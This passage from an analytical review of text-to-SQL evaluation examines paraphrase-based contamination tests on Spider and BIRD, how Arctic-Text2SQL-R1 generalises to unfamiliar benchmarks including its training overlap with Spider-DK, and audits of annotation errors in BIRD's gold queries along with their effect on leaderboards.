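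The Spider curve also doesn't match their description of contamination. They expect a model that has memorised questions to stay stable under small changes and then fall sharply under larger ones. SParC and CoSQL fit that pattern better than Spider, where accuracy fell from the first rank.

### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

Human annotators compared 300 Spider paraphrases with their originals, 100 each from ranks 1, 5 and 10, without knowing the ranks. They judged more than 85% equivalent, with no systematic difference between ranks.

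This helps rule out one explanation of the slope, but changes in meaning could still cause a large loss at every rank. If 14% of paraphrases changed the meaning and a model that scores 77% on the originals failed all of those paraphrases, it would lose about 11 points without having memorised anything. In practice the loss would be smaller, since some changes in meaning are harmless. With 100 pairs per rank, a difference in faithfulness of up to about 10 points between rank 1 and rank 10 could also have gone unnoticed.

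One printed example shows how an unfaithful paraphrase can count against a model. The original Spider question asks for "all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from". At rank 8 it became "From how many unique countries do singers with an age greater than 20 hail?" The model returned a count, which correctly answers the new question, but the gold query returns a list. Safarzadeh and colleagues present this as a model failure.

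The other three paraphrases of that question are faithful, and the model still failed them. It left out the SQL keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, when the question said "unique" or "different" instead of "distinct". Older parsers made similar mistakes on hand-written variants of Spider that left out the words matching the query, even though the parsers had never trained on those questions.

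### Three benchmarks from one family

The age trend appears to rest on four benchmarks, three of which are closely related. For *SParC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 15 students wrote 4,298 question sequences about Spider's 200 databases. Each sequence was a series of smaller questions meant to answer a Spider question. For *CoSQL* (Er, Yu and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers held 3,007 dialogues, also about Spider's databases and with Spider questions as goals. Both teams followed Spider's rules for choosing among equivalent SQL queries.

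*Conversational Text-to-SQL* (2023) reports that Spider, SParC and CoSQL also divide the databases in the same way, so their development splits cover the same 20 databases. A model that had memorised those schemas from Spider would have an advantage on SParC and CoSQL too. The comparison is therefore closer to one between two groups, Spider's family and BIRD, which differ in much more than age.

The order within the family is also weak evidence, because the three benchmarks came out within 13 months of each other and were all several years old when developers trained the six models. The conversation format is a simpler explanation for the later declines on SParC and CoSQL. The unchanged earlier questions still name relevant tables and conditions, so rewording the last question alters only part of the input. Paraphrases written from the gold query may also spell out what the original question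 left implicit, such as whose name "their name" refers to. That would make some of them easier than the originals and could explain the early gains.

A benchmark outside the family provides a better test of whether age matters. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, used the same prompt on Spider, BIRD and FIBEN, a financial benchmark from 2020 with a single database of 41 tables. LLaMA 3.3 70B lost about 10 points on Spider and 2 on BIRD. On FIBEN its accuracy fell from about 42% to 38%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with 246 questions. FIBEN is much closer in age to CoSQL than to BIRD, yet its result looks more like BIRD's. It is less widely used than Spider and so may have fewer copies online, in which case its age is a poor measure of exposure.

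A benchmark's age does not clearly predict paraphrase losses in other fields either. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models, most of which did worse on the paraphrases. More models tended to do worse on older benchmarks, as expected, but the correlation with release date (−0.33) was not statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, all released between 2017 and 2020, the study was unlikely to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

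Memon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce many of BIRD's gold queries from memory, so the benchmark is no longer too recent to have leaked, even if it was for SPENCE's six models.

### Why BIRD's scores might stay flat

The hints that BIRD supplies as "external knowledge" could protect a model from changes in wording. One question asks how many schools opened per month in Alameda County in 1980 "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District", and the hint explains that this phrase means `DOC = 52`. GPT-5 worked from the gold query, so its paraphrases contain the code, as in "with a DOC value of 52". They therefore give the model the hardest part of the question, which is how the database encodes the district type.

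The models apparently received the hint as well, since the query shown for the original question uses the code 52, which does not appear in the question. If the same hint accompanied every paraphrase, part of the answer would stay fixed however GPT-5 reworded the question.

Li and colleagues found that hints helped every model they tested on BIRD, at every level of difficulty. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), which converts BIRD to the database system MongoDB, reports gains of 12 to 19 points from the hints. GPT-OSS-120B, one of SPENCE's six models, rose from 44.5% to 62.5%.

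Paraphrasing from the gold query can also repair a faulty question. The Alpine County question in BIRD asks for the number of "active and closed District Community Day Schools". All ten paraphrases ask about active and closed schools in general, presumably because the gold query has no condition for the type of school. If so, a model that follows the original question exactly is marked wrong on it but right on the paraphrases. Such gains would offset losses on other questions, and BIRD has many faulty labels. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* argues more generally that paraphrases written from the gold query help most when the original questions are noisy or underspecified.

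Even if these problems were solved, a flat curve would not prove that a benchmark is clean. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on reworded copies of test items could raise scores on other items of the same benchmark about as much as fine-tuning on exact copies did. A model trained on many wordings of BIRD's questions might have an inflated score and still do well on new paraphrases.

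### How much ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain

Three of the same researchers had already found most of the Spider result in tests from 2025. LLaMA 3.1 405B and LLaMA 3.3 70B each lost about 10 points on paraphrases, and GPT-4o-mini lost 12. At the time, the researchers attributed the drops to brittleness, or poor handling of variation in language. Dave and colleagues also classify those results under robustness in their survey. The case for contamination therefore depends on the ranking by grammar and the comparison across benchmarks, which SPENCE added.

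Two details from 2025 fit brittleness better than memorisation. First, LLaMA 3.1 8B lost 20 points, twice as much as the larger LLaMA models, although small models usually memorise less. However, each model wrote its own paraphrases, so the small model's may simply have been worse. Second, LLaMA 3.3 70B lost 28 points on Spider questions whose gold query sorts its results and 5 points on the rest. The sorting questions made up 22% of the total but about 60% of the loss. There is no obvious reason why a model would have memorised those in particular, whereas a paraphrase can easily be vague about what to sort by.

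Models also change their answers when a paraphrase is faithful. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with carefully checked paraphrases. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For one model on a factual benchmark, the most common result across paraphrases differed from the original result on 23% of questions, although overall accuracy stayed the same.

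Rewording questions can lower accuracy more on Spider than on BIRD even without contamination, because it can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong. If each happened to 15% of the relevant answers, LLaMA 3.3 70B, which starts at about 77% on Spider, would lose 11.6 points there and gain 3.5, a net loss of 8. On BIRD, where it starts at about 55%, it would lose 8.3 points and gain 6.8, a net loss of 1.5. Real models probably recover wrong answers less often than they lose right ones, so this doesn't fully explain the gap. But it shows that equal sensitivity to wording can produce unequal drops, contrary to the assumption behind the main argument for contamination.

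### Controls that could separate the explanations

The most useful control would be a new benchmark in Spider's style that no model has seen. Its makers would follow Spider's annotation rules on new databases, keep the questions private, and paraphrase, rank and filter them in the same way. If accuracy fell as steeply as on Spider, memorisation could not be the cause. If accuracy started at a similar level and stayed flat, contamination would become the leading explanation for Spider's decline. The encrypted Termite set is already close to this design, and its 202 questions should be enough to detect a 10-point drop, though not the exact shape of the accuracy curve.

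SPENCE also needs a test on models whose exposure is known. Researchers could train copies of an open model on Spider's development questions for different numbers of passes and check whether the curve steepens with exposure. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) runs this kind of test on models that answer questions about images. In one set of experiments, deliberately contaminated models lost 9 to 26 points on altered test items, and models trained on paraphrased items still lost 12 to 16. Without a similar calibration for text-to-SQL, nobody knows how large a drop memorisation would cause on Spider.

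The first step for BIRD is to run the paraphrases with the hints removed, and then with the hints reworded, to see how much the scores depend on them. GPT-5 should also paraphrase the original question without seeing the gold query, so that it can't add codes or drop conditions. Reporting how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right at each rank would show whether BIRD's flat line reflects stable answers or losses and gains that cancel out, and would need no new model runs.

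## Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 on six benchmarks

Researchers usually have to guess what general language models saw in training. Snowflake, a cloud data company, removed much of that guesswork for Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 ("Arctic" below), its family of three text-to-SQL models from May 2025. It disclosed that it trained them on BIRD's training split and Spider's training and development splits. In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report scores on six benchmarks, three of which have no connection to that data. The results show how much of the gain on familiar tests carried over to unfamiliar ones.

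### Two rounds of training

Arctic started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, an open language model for programming, in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It then went through two rounds of text-to-SQL training, and Snowflake ran only the second.

The first round produced OmniSQL, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the training splits of Spider and BIRD and on SynSQL-2.5M, a collection of about 2.5 million examples (*OmniSQL*, 2025). Language models generated all of SynSQL, including the databases, questions, queries and step-by-step solutions. Its queries average 57 words, compared with 25 in BIRD and 15 in Spider.

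Snowflake applied reinforcement learning to the OmniSQL models. BIRD's training split has 9,428 questions, while Spider has 8,659 in its training split and 1,034 in its development split. Yao and colleagues dropped examples whose gold query returned an empty result, including about 1,700 from Spider.

The researchers also added synthetic examples from Gretel-Synth, a dataset that has schemas but no rows. They used GPT-4o to generate the rows, added distractor tables, and kept only queries longer than 160 characters. Training on these examples lowered accuracy until they filtered them again, keeping only questions that their best 32B model answered correctly at least once in ten tries. That filter removes many faulty examples, but probably also some hard, valid ones.

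Snowflake's execution reward has three levels. A query earns 1 if it returns the gold result, 0.1 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 if it fails to run. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward R with the others in its group, meaning the queries that the model wrote for the same question:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four queries receive rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the values of A are 1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. Training makes the correct query more probable and the other three less probable, especially the one that failed to run. If all four receive the same reward, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

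This reward does not depend on how a query is written, so it does not push the model to copy the annotators' table abbreviations or their choice among equivalent SQL patterns. But it does reward habits that change the result, such as returning an ID instead of a name, or one row when several tie, so a model can still overfit to a benchmark's conventions.

### Three related tests and three unfamiliar ones

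Yao and colleagues warn that a model can do well on the usual benchmarks by overfitting to them, and give this as a reason for testing more widely.

| Benchmark | Questions | Relation to Arctic's training data |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, development split | 1,534 | New databases, same annotation project |
| Spider, test split | 2,147 | New databases, same annotation project |
| Spider-DK | 535 | Made from Spider's development split |
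| Spider 2.0-SQLite | 135 | None; part of a later benchmark on enterprise databases |
| EHRSQL | 1,008 | None; hospital records |
| ScienceBenchmark | 299 | None; three research databases |

EHRSQL (2022) has about 24,000 examples, all on electronic medical records, according to the survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025). The questions often involve medical terms and complicated time conditions. The queries use 3.6 tables on average but contain few joins, because they tend to nest one query inside another. Nesting appears in 17,989 of EHRSQL's gold queries, compared with 843 in BIRD's public splits.

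Many EHRSQL questions have no answer in the database. The OmniSQL paper removes these, along with questions whose gold query returns nothing, which leaves 1,008 questions. Removing the empty gold results avoids the misleading scores they caused on some older datasets.

The three unfamiliar benchmarks are all public, so Qwen2.5-Coder may have seen parts of them in pretraining. Neither later round of training used them.

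### The results for the released models

The table gives execution accuracy in per cent, with one query per question. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o as a general model from the same period.

| Model | BIRD dev | Spider test | Spider-DK | Spider 2.0-SQLite | EHRSQL | ScienceBenchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50.9 | 82.2 | 67.5 | 4.4 | 24.3 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| OmniSQL 7B | 63.9 | 87.9 | 76.1 | 13.3 | 34.9 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
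| Arctic 7B | 68.9 | 88.8 | 81.5 | 15.6 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.5 | 86.6 | 73.6 | 11.1 | 31.6 | 52.2 | 52.8 |
| OmniSQL 14B | 64.2 | 88.3 | 72.9 | 12.6 | 39.9 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Arctic 14B | 70.1 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 16.3 | 40.7 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 17.0 | 44.9 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

The 32B Arctic model scored 70.5% on BIRD's development split and averaged 59.5% over the six benchmarks. Its untrained base averaged 55.3% and the 32B OmniSQL model 57.1%.

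Snowflake announced the models as showing "strong generalization", and even the 7B model averages 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o across the six benchmarks. That lead comes entirely from BIRD, Spider and Spider-DK, where Arctic 7B scores 5.6 to 8.6 points higher. It scores lower than GPT-4o on all three unfamiliar benchmarks, by 8.2 points on EHRSQL. On those three alone, GPT-4o averages 39.1% and Arctic 7B 34.7%. Arctic 14B nearly matches GPT-4o, with 38.4%.

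Snowflake's model card, *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B*, gives 68.5% on BIRD's hidden test and 68.9% on the development split. The 32B model did slightly better on the hidden test, at 71.83%. The hidden-test scores would probably have been lower if Snowflake had tuned heavily to the development questions, but they can't show whether the models overfit to BIRD's conventions, which both splits share.

### Which round of training carried over

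Arctic scores much higher than its untrained base on every benchmark. The 7B model gained 18.0 points on BIRD, 6.6 on Spider and an average of 10.1 on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. The reinforcement learning looks less effective when the two rounds of training are assessed separately.

| Training step | BIRD dev | Spider test | Spider-DK | Mean of the three unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
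| 7B, base to OmniSQL | +13.0 | +5.7 | +8.6 | +8.2 |
| 7B, OmniSQL to Arctic | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.4 | +1.9 |
| 14B, base to OmniSQL | +2.7 | +1.7 | −0.7 | +4.8 |
| 14B, OmniSQL to Arctic | +5.9 | +1.1 | +6.5 | +1.9 |

Most of the improvement on unfamiliar databases came from the first round, with its millions of synthetic examples. The second round raised scores on BIRD and Spider-DK by 5 to 6.5 points and on the unfamiliar tests by about 2. The full scores for the 32B model show the same pattern. Its reported average implies a mean of 57.3% on the five benchmarks other than BIRD, 1.7 points above OmniSQL, while its BIRD score rose by 6.0 points.

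The 7B model's second-round gains on the unfamiliar tests amount to few questions, so they provide little evidence. Arctic correctly answered about 77 more questions than OmniSQL on BIRD, but only 18 more on EHRSQL, 5 more on ScienceBenchmark and 3 more on Spider 2.0-SQLite. Chance could explain the last two gains. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), the same Arctic model scored 14.1% on Spider 2.0-SQLite instead of 15.6% when run inside another system, a difference of two questions.

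Difficulty explains part of the contrast, since hard tests can keep gains small. But the first round raised EHRSQL scores by 10.6 points for the 7B model and 8.3 for the 14B, so that test had room for improvement. OmniSQL may have already made the easier gains, leaving fewer for Snowflake's training.

Differences in measurement are a more awkward problem. Yao and colleagues took most of OmniSQL's scores from its own paper but reran Spider 2.0-SQLite because the benchmark had changed. Prompts also affect scores. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.1% on BIRD's development split with OmniSQL's prompt, compared with a published 57.4%.

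Yang and colleagues measured the untrained 7B base at 54.6% on BIRD and 61.3% on Spider-DK, compared with 50.9% and 67.5% in the table above. The exact gains are therefore uncertain by several points. However, a difference in prompts could produce the pattern in the second round only if it affected some benchmarks much more than others.

### Training on BIRD alone

Yao and colleagues also ran two versions of the second round on OmniSQL 7B, one trained only on BIRD and one trained on BIRD, Spider and Gretel-Synth. The first row below is the starting model.

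| Data for reinforcement learning | BIRD dev | Spider test | Spider-DK | Spider 2.0-SQLite | EHRSQL | ScienceBenchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (OmniSQL 7B) | 63.9 | 87.9 | 76.1 | 13.3 | 34.9 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| BIRD only | 67.6 | 87.8 | 76.3 | 8.9 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| BIRD, Spider, Gretel-Synth | 67.7 | 88.2 | 79.1 | 11.9 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

Training on BIRD alone raised the BIRD score by 3.7 points, or about 57 questions, but raised no other benchmark score by more than 0.3 points. The average score did not rise, so the BIRD score alone would have overstated the model's improvement.

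The fall on Spider 2.0-SQLite deserves less weight because it is only six correct answers, from 18 to 12, and OmniSQL's own paper reports 14 on an earlier version of the test. The average over the other five benchmarks rises by 0.8 points, nearly all of it from BIRD.

Yao and colleagues compare the two trained versions with each other, and take the 1.4-point difference in their averages as a sign that training on BIRD alone risks overfitting. The difference is small when counted in questions:

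| Benchmark | Extra correct answers with the broader data |
|---|---|
| BIRD dev | 1 or 2 of 1,534 |
| Spider test | about 9 of 2,147 |
| Spider-DK | 15 of 535 |
| Spider 2.0-SQLite | 4 of 135 |
| EHRSQL | 6 of 1,008 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 4 of 299 |

The broader data produced about 40 more correct answers out of 5,658, or 0.7%. The average rises by twice as much because it weights every benchmark equally, regardless of size. Four extra correct answers on Spider 2.0-SQLite account for more than a third of the rise, and Spider-DK accounts for another third. On the other four benchmarks, the broader data added 0.6 points on average. The comparison with the starting model is much stronger evidence of overfitting than the one Yao and colleagues draw.

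Training on BIRD alone can have broader effects. In *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a general model, on BIRD alone using Arctic's reward. They used a stricter form of execution accuracy that also checks duplicate rows. The model gained 7.3 points on BIRD, 4.5 on Spider's test split and 4.2 on EHRSQL, so its gain on medical records was more than half its gain on BIRD.

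The starting model may explain the difference. Qwen3-4B had no text-to-SQL training comparable to OmniSQL's, so it could still learn skills that help on any database, such as reading a schema carefully and returning only what was requested. OmniSQL already had most of those skills, which would leave mainly BIRD's conventions to learn. The two experiments also differ in model family and training method, so this is only a plausible explanation.

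Papicchio and colleagues also tried a reward that gives partial credit when a query returns some of the right cells. It beat Arctic's reward by 3.3 points on BIRD, but the gain again almost disappeared on a database from another source, shrinking to 0.3 points on EHRSQL.

BIRD's leaderboard gives developers little reason to look for this. Dave and colleagues report that Snowflake's competitor Databricks later reached 73.56% on the hidden test, 1.7 points above Arctic, with a 32B model that used no training data beyond BIRD. The model may also work well on other databases, but a team can top the leaderboard without showing that.

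### The overlap with Spider-DK

Spider-DK is a poor test of Arctic because its questions come from Spider's development split, which Snowflake used for training. Of the 535 questions, 270 are unchanged, so about half the test was in Arctic's training data, apart from any questions that the filter for empty results removed. The rest are edited, often by only a word or two, and use the same databases.

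This is contamination in the ordinary sense, but milder than training directly on the gold queries. During reinforcement learning, Arctic generated its own queries for those questions and received a reward when the result matched the gold query's result, so it never had to reproduce the gold query itself.

Yao and colleagues do not discuss the overlap. They present the gains on Spider-DK as evidence of the models' "robustness and domain coverage", and the limitations they list concern other matters, such as prompts and training settings. The overlap affects all three released models and possibly the 7B run with broader data, for which they list Spider without specifying the splits. Their BIRD-only runs did not add this overlap, and OmniSQL used only Spider's training split.

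Two other papers note that Arctic trained on Spider, but neither mentions that the data included the development split, which is the more serious overlap. Papicchio and colleagues left Arctic out of their comparison because training on Spider would undermine a test of generalisation on Spider's variants, though they kept OmniSQL, which had also trained on Spider. Yang and colleagues point out that Arctic needed Spider data to reach its Spider-DK score.

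Arctic 7B answered 29 more Spider-DK questions correctly than OmniSQL 7B, and the overlap could explain the whole gain. OmniSQL gets about 86% of Spider's development questions right, so it would probably miss around 37 of the 270 that Spider-DK reuses unchanged. Arctic could have gained those 29 answers by learning most of the 37 during training. Some of its newly "correct" answers could even be learned mistakes, since faulty gold queries cause many of the remaining failures on Spider's development split.

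The runs on OmniSQL 7B show a similar pattern. Training on BIRD alone raised the Spider-DK score only from 76.1% to 76.3%. The score rose to 79.1% when Spider and Gretel-Synth were added to the training data, and the released model reached 81.5%. On Spider's test split, whose questions were not in the training data, the broader data added only 0.4 points, although scores there were already near 88%.

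But a model can do well on Spider-DK without this advantage. Papicchio and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on BIRD, using Arctic's reward, and it gained about 7 points on Spider-DK. Yang and colleagues' system also trained only on BIRD and reached 78.1%, though it uses three 7B models and chooses among eight attempts. Arctic might have scored well on a clean test too. Snowflake could show how much the overlap contributed by reporting accuracy separately for the 270 unchanged and 265 edited questions. If the gain is mostly on the unchanged questions, the model probably learned them during training.

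Arctic 7B's lead over GPT-4o disappears when Spider-DK is left out. On the remaining five benchmarks, Arctic 7B averages 52.4% and GPT-4o 52.5%, while Arctic 14B still leads with 54.9%. The 7B model card makes this harder to spot because its table of scores omits Spider-DK but its average includes it.

### Moving every training question to a new schema

Even without leaked questions, training on many questions about the same few databases can encourage memorisation. BIRD's training split has about 137 questions per database, and Spider's has about 59. A model can learn which columns a database's questions tend to need, or how its tables usually join, and rely on these patterns instead of the schema.

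Yao and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to expand their training data. They asked language models to write new, more complex questions for BIRD's databases, and checked that every query ran and returned data. The extra examples mostly failed to improve generalisation. They blamed overfitting, caused by a lack of variety in the questions and too many examples of schema-specific patterns.

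Snowflake's *Arctic-Text2SQL-R2* (2026), a post about the model's successor, describes a different approach called regrounding. It keeps the analysis a question asks for but moves the question to a database with a different subject, names and data. For example, a question about which shops had falling sales for three months in a row might become one about which hospital wards had falling admissions. In R2's training data, every question has its own schema, so remembering the tables from one question helps little with the next.

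Regrounding deals with memorised schemas, but not with every kind of overfitting. If the original questions share a style or a way of handling ties, the regrounded versions can keep it. Each new schema also needs a new gold query, which may introduce errors.

Snowflake also changed the reward to exclude lucky matches like the one in the bookshop example, which it calls reward collisions. A query that takes the top five rows, for instance, returns the same result as one that includes ties if no rows tie for fifth place. For R2, the researchers listed likely near-misses for a gold query and added rows to the training database until each near-miss returned a different result from the gold query. Zhong and colleagues built test suites in a similar way, but for scoring rather than training.

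Snowflake reports that its R2 model beat every general model it tried, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on its hardest internal test. R2 led Qwen3.6, the general model closest to it in size, by about 15 points. The test is private, so outsiders can't check its questions or gold queries. It uses Snowflake's own dialect of SQL, which also dominated R2's training data, so the results are weak evidence of how R2 would perform on other databases. Snowflake also describes the test as deliberately difficult for leading models. If it picked questions because those models had failed them, the comparison would favour R2.

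The scores also don't show whether regrounding works, because Snowflake made other changes from R2's predecessor to R2. It changed the reward, trained on a large collection of Snowflake code and documentation, and more than tripled the length of text the model could take in during training. Snowflake reports no score for a version without regrounding. It would be useful to train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with the original schemas and one with a new schema for each question, and compare them on EHRSQL and other databases that neither copy was trained on.

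## Training on BIRD's faulty labels

A model that learns the annotators' mistakes in training can score higher on their benchmark while getting worse at SQL. Suppose ten test questions require the keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, and the annotators left it out of seven of the gold queries. If duplicates affect every result, a model that always includes the keyword gets three questions right on the public test and ten on a corrected one, while a model that never includes it gets seven and zero.

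Faulty labels could therefore be one reason training OmniSQL on BIRD alone raised its BIRD score but almost none of its other scores. Four researchers at the University of Illinois have looked into this in two papers, correcting some of BIRD's test questions in the first and some of its training questions in the second.

### An audit of the gold queries

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. BIRD Mini-Dev is a subset of 498 distinct questions that BIRD's makers chose from the public development split. Spider 2.0-Snow is a later benchmark with 547 questions on enterprise databases that average 812 columns each. The audit covered the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose gold queries were public.

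According to Jin and colleagues, Wretblad and colleagues (2024) had already reported errors in 49% of BIRD's financial questions, and a team at Arcwise had listed 161 faulty questions in BIRD's Mini-Dev, or 32% of the set.

The new audit began with an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each question, the agent ran queries on the database to check the gold query step by step, then wrote a report on any errors it suspected. Two of the four researchers independently checked each report of a suspected error, and all four discussed any disagreements. In Mini-Dev, they confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 suspected errors. They then looked for similar errors in other questions about the same databases and added the errors Arcwise had found.

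They found errors in 263 of the 498 Mini-Dev questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four types, and some questions have more than one.

| Type of error | Example from BIRD | Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold query does not match the question | The question excludes the ends of a range, but `BETWEEN` includes them | 77 | 37 |
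| The gold query misreads the database | An event has several budget rows, but the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | "Grades 1 through 12" is equated with K-12, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

A question about trading cards shows how an annotator can misread a database. It asks what percentage of cards without power are in French. One table has a row for each card, and another has a row for each translation of a card. In simplified form, the gold query is:

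```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(language = 'French') / COUNT(cards.id)
FROM cards JOIN foreign_data ON cards.uuid = foreign_data.uuid
WHERE power IS NULL OR power = '*';
```

After the join, a card with five translations appears five times, so the query divides by the number of translations instead of the number of cards. It returns 13%. The right answer is 48%, because 14,892 of the database's 31,053 cards without power have a French translation. A correct query counts each card once, with `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)`, and keeps the cards that have no translation.

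The audit's 52.8% error rate includes ambiguous questions and inaccurate hints, so it does not mean that half of the gold queries return the wrong answer. The same four researchers later reported on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, made with Arcwise, in *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They changed 80 gold queries (16%) in the version that keeps the original questions and hints, and 132 in the version that also corrects them.

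Some of the corrections are debatable. BIRD's Formula 1 questions leave out drivers who ended a race one or more laps behind the winner. The researchers called this an error in the preprint of the audit because those drivers did finish. In the published version, they count such drivers as finishers only if they covered at least 90% of the winner's distance.

The audit could also have missed errors, because people mainly checked what the agent had flagged. When Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of agent on BIRD's training questions, it found only 24.5% of the errors that experts identified.

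Some errors in Spider 2.0-Snow give a system no fair chance of answering correctly. In seven questions, for example, the gold query removes quotation marks from the results, although the question doesn't ask for this. The Spider 2.0 team reworded 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025, but this lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and Jin and colleagues found that the rewording had added new errors to six questions. The team also updated gold queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the current rate may differ.

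### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

Jin and colleagues then drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development split and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. In six cases they also added rows to the database, so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by luck. They ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both the original and the corrected questions.

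Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. The table shows ten of these systems. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers corrected only the gold queries.

| System | Original score | Corrected score | Change in rank | Score with only gold queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62 | 81 | 7th to 1st | 80 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 81 | 6th to 1st | 75 |
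| Alpha-SQL | 65 | 78 | 5th to 3rd | 76 |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 75 | 14th to 5th | 70 |
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 71 | 1st to 7th | 69 |
| OmniSQL | 60 | 69 | 9th to 11th | 71 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 69 | 2nd to 11th | 71 |
| GSR | 66 | 68 | 4th to 13th | 75 |
| DTS-SQL | 60 | 56 | 9th to 15th | 58 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | 15th to 16th | 58 |

Faulty labels had lowered the score of CHESS, which runs on GPT-4o. Correcting only the gold query changed the grade of its answer from wrong to right on 12 questions. In five of these, including the one about French cards, the annotators had left out `DISTINCT`.

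SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, made the same mistake as the annotators on two of those five questions. The original test therefore marked wrong queries from CodeS as correct and correct queries from CHESS as wrong.

Those two questions account for only a small part of the fall in CodeS's score. It lost 13 questions and gained 9, and a net loss of four could easily be chance. For ten of the 13, the researchers had also changed the question or the hint. When they corrected only the gold queries, its score rose by 2 points.

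Jin and colleagues list four of the 16 systems as fine-tuned: CodeS, DTS-SQL, OmniSQL and CSC-SQL. The corrections raised the scores of these four by an average of 2 points and those of the other twelve by 10. With only the gold queries corrected, the average gains were 3.5 and 9.5 points. The fine-tuned systems' smaller gains are what one would expect if fine-tuning had taught the models some of the annotators' mistakes.

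The two other systems whose scores fell also rely on training data, although neither is classified as fine-tuned in that list. Contextual-SQL uses a model trained on BIRD's training split to choose among its candidate queries, and OpenSearch-SQL puts training examples in its prompts.

Most of the systems that gained a lot use GPT-4o, so the difference could partly reflect a stronger underlying model. But Alpha-SQL gained 13 points using an open 32-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. OmniSQL trained on BIRD and still gained 9 points, possibly because its 2.5 million synthetic examples diluted what it learned from BIRD's annotators.

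The rank changes look larger than the score changes because many systems had similar scores. Ten of the 16 had scored between 56 and 62 on the original questions. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by 2 points.

Jin and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated well with the ranking on the full development split (0.85) but weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32).

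The corrected ranking isn't very stable either. GSR ranks third if only the gold queries are corrected and 13th if the questions and hints are corrected too, while CHESS ranks first in both cases. The test is good evidence that faulty labels distort the leaderboard, but 100 questions are too few to establish the true order of most of the systems.

### Correcting 2,500 training questions

The comparison of the 16 systems can only suggest that training on faulty labels does harm, because the systems differ in many other ways. A direct test would train the same base model on two sets of labels. For ReViSQL, Zhu and colleagues had SQL experts correct 2,500 questions from BIRD's training split.

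One expert corrected the question, the hint and the gold query, using an AI reviewer's report as a starting point. A second expert independently wrote a correction, compared the two, and returned the item if the first correction was wrong. About 16% of corrections failed this check the first time. In five cases the experts still disagreed, so a group of three voted.

The experts found at least one error in 61.1% of the items. They changed 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the hints. They discarded 1.5% of the items as unanswerable, such as a question about American suppliers for a database that does not record where suppliers are. This left 2,462 questions. Pourreza and Rafiei had earlier found errors in 18.2% of a sample of BIRD's training questions, but they had looked for only three kinds of error.

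Many of the errors are simple. One question asked about people who directed "at least 10" films, but its hint gave the condition as more than 10. Other gold queries averaged over missing values, returned only one car when several tied for the lowest price, or counted a student once for every course. On average, the corrected queries contain about three times as many subqueries as BIRD's training queries, so BIRD's annotators had tended to write queries that were too simple.

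The experts changed a far larger share of gold queries in the training data than in Mini-Dev. BIRD's organisers repaired the development split in 2023, which may explain part of the difference. The experts may also have applied a stricter standard to the training data.

### Two changes to the reward

In its basic form, ReViSQL trains with the usual execution reward. A version called ReViSQL-BIRD adds two refinements.

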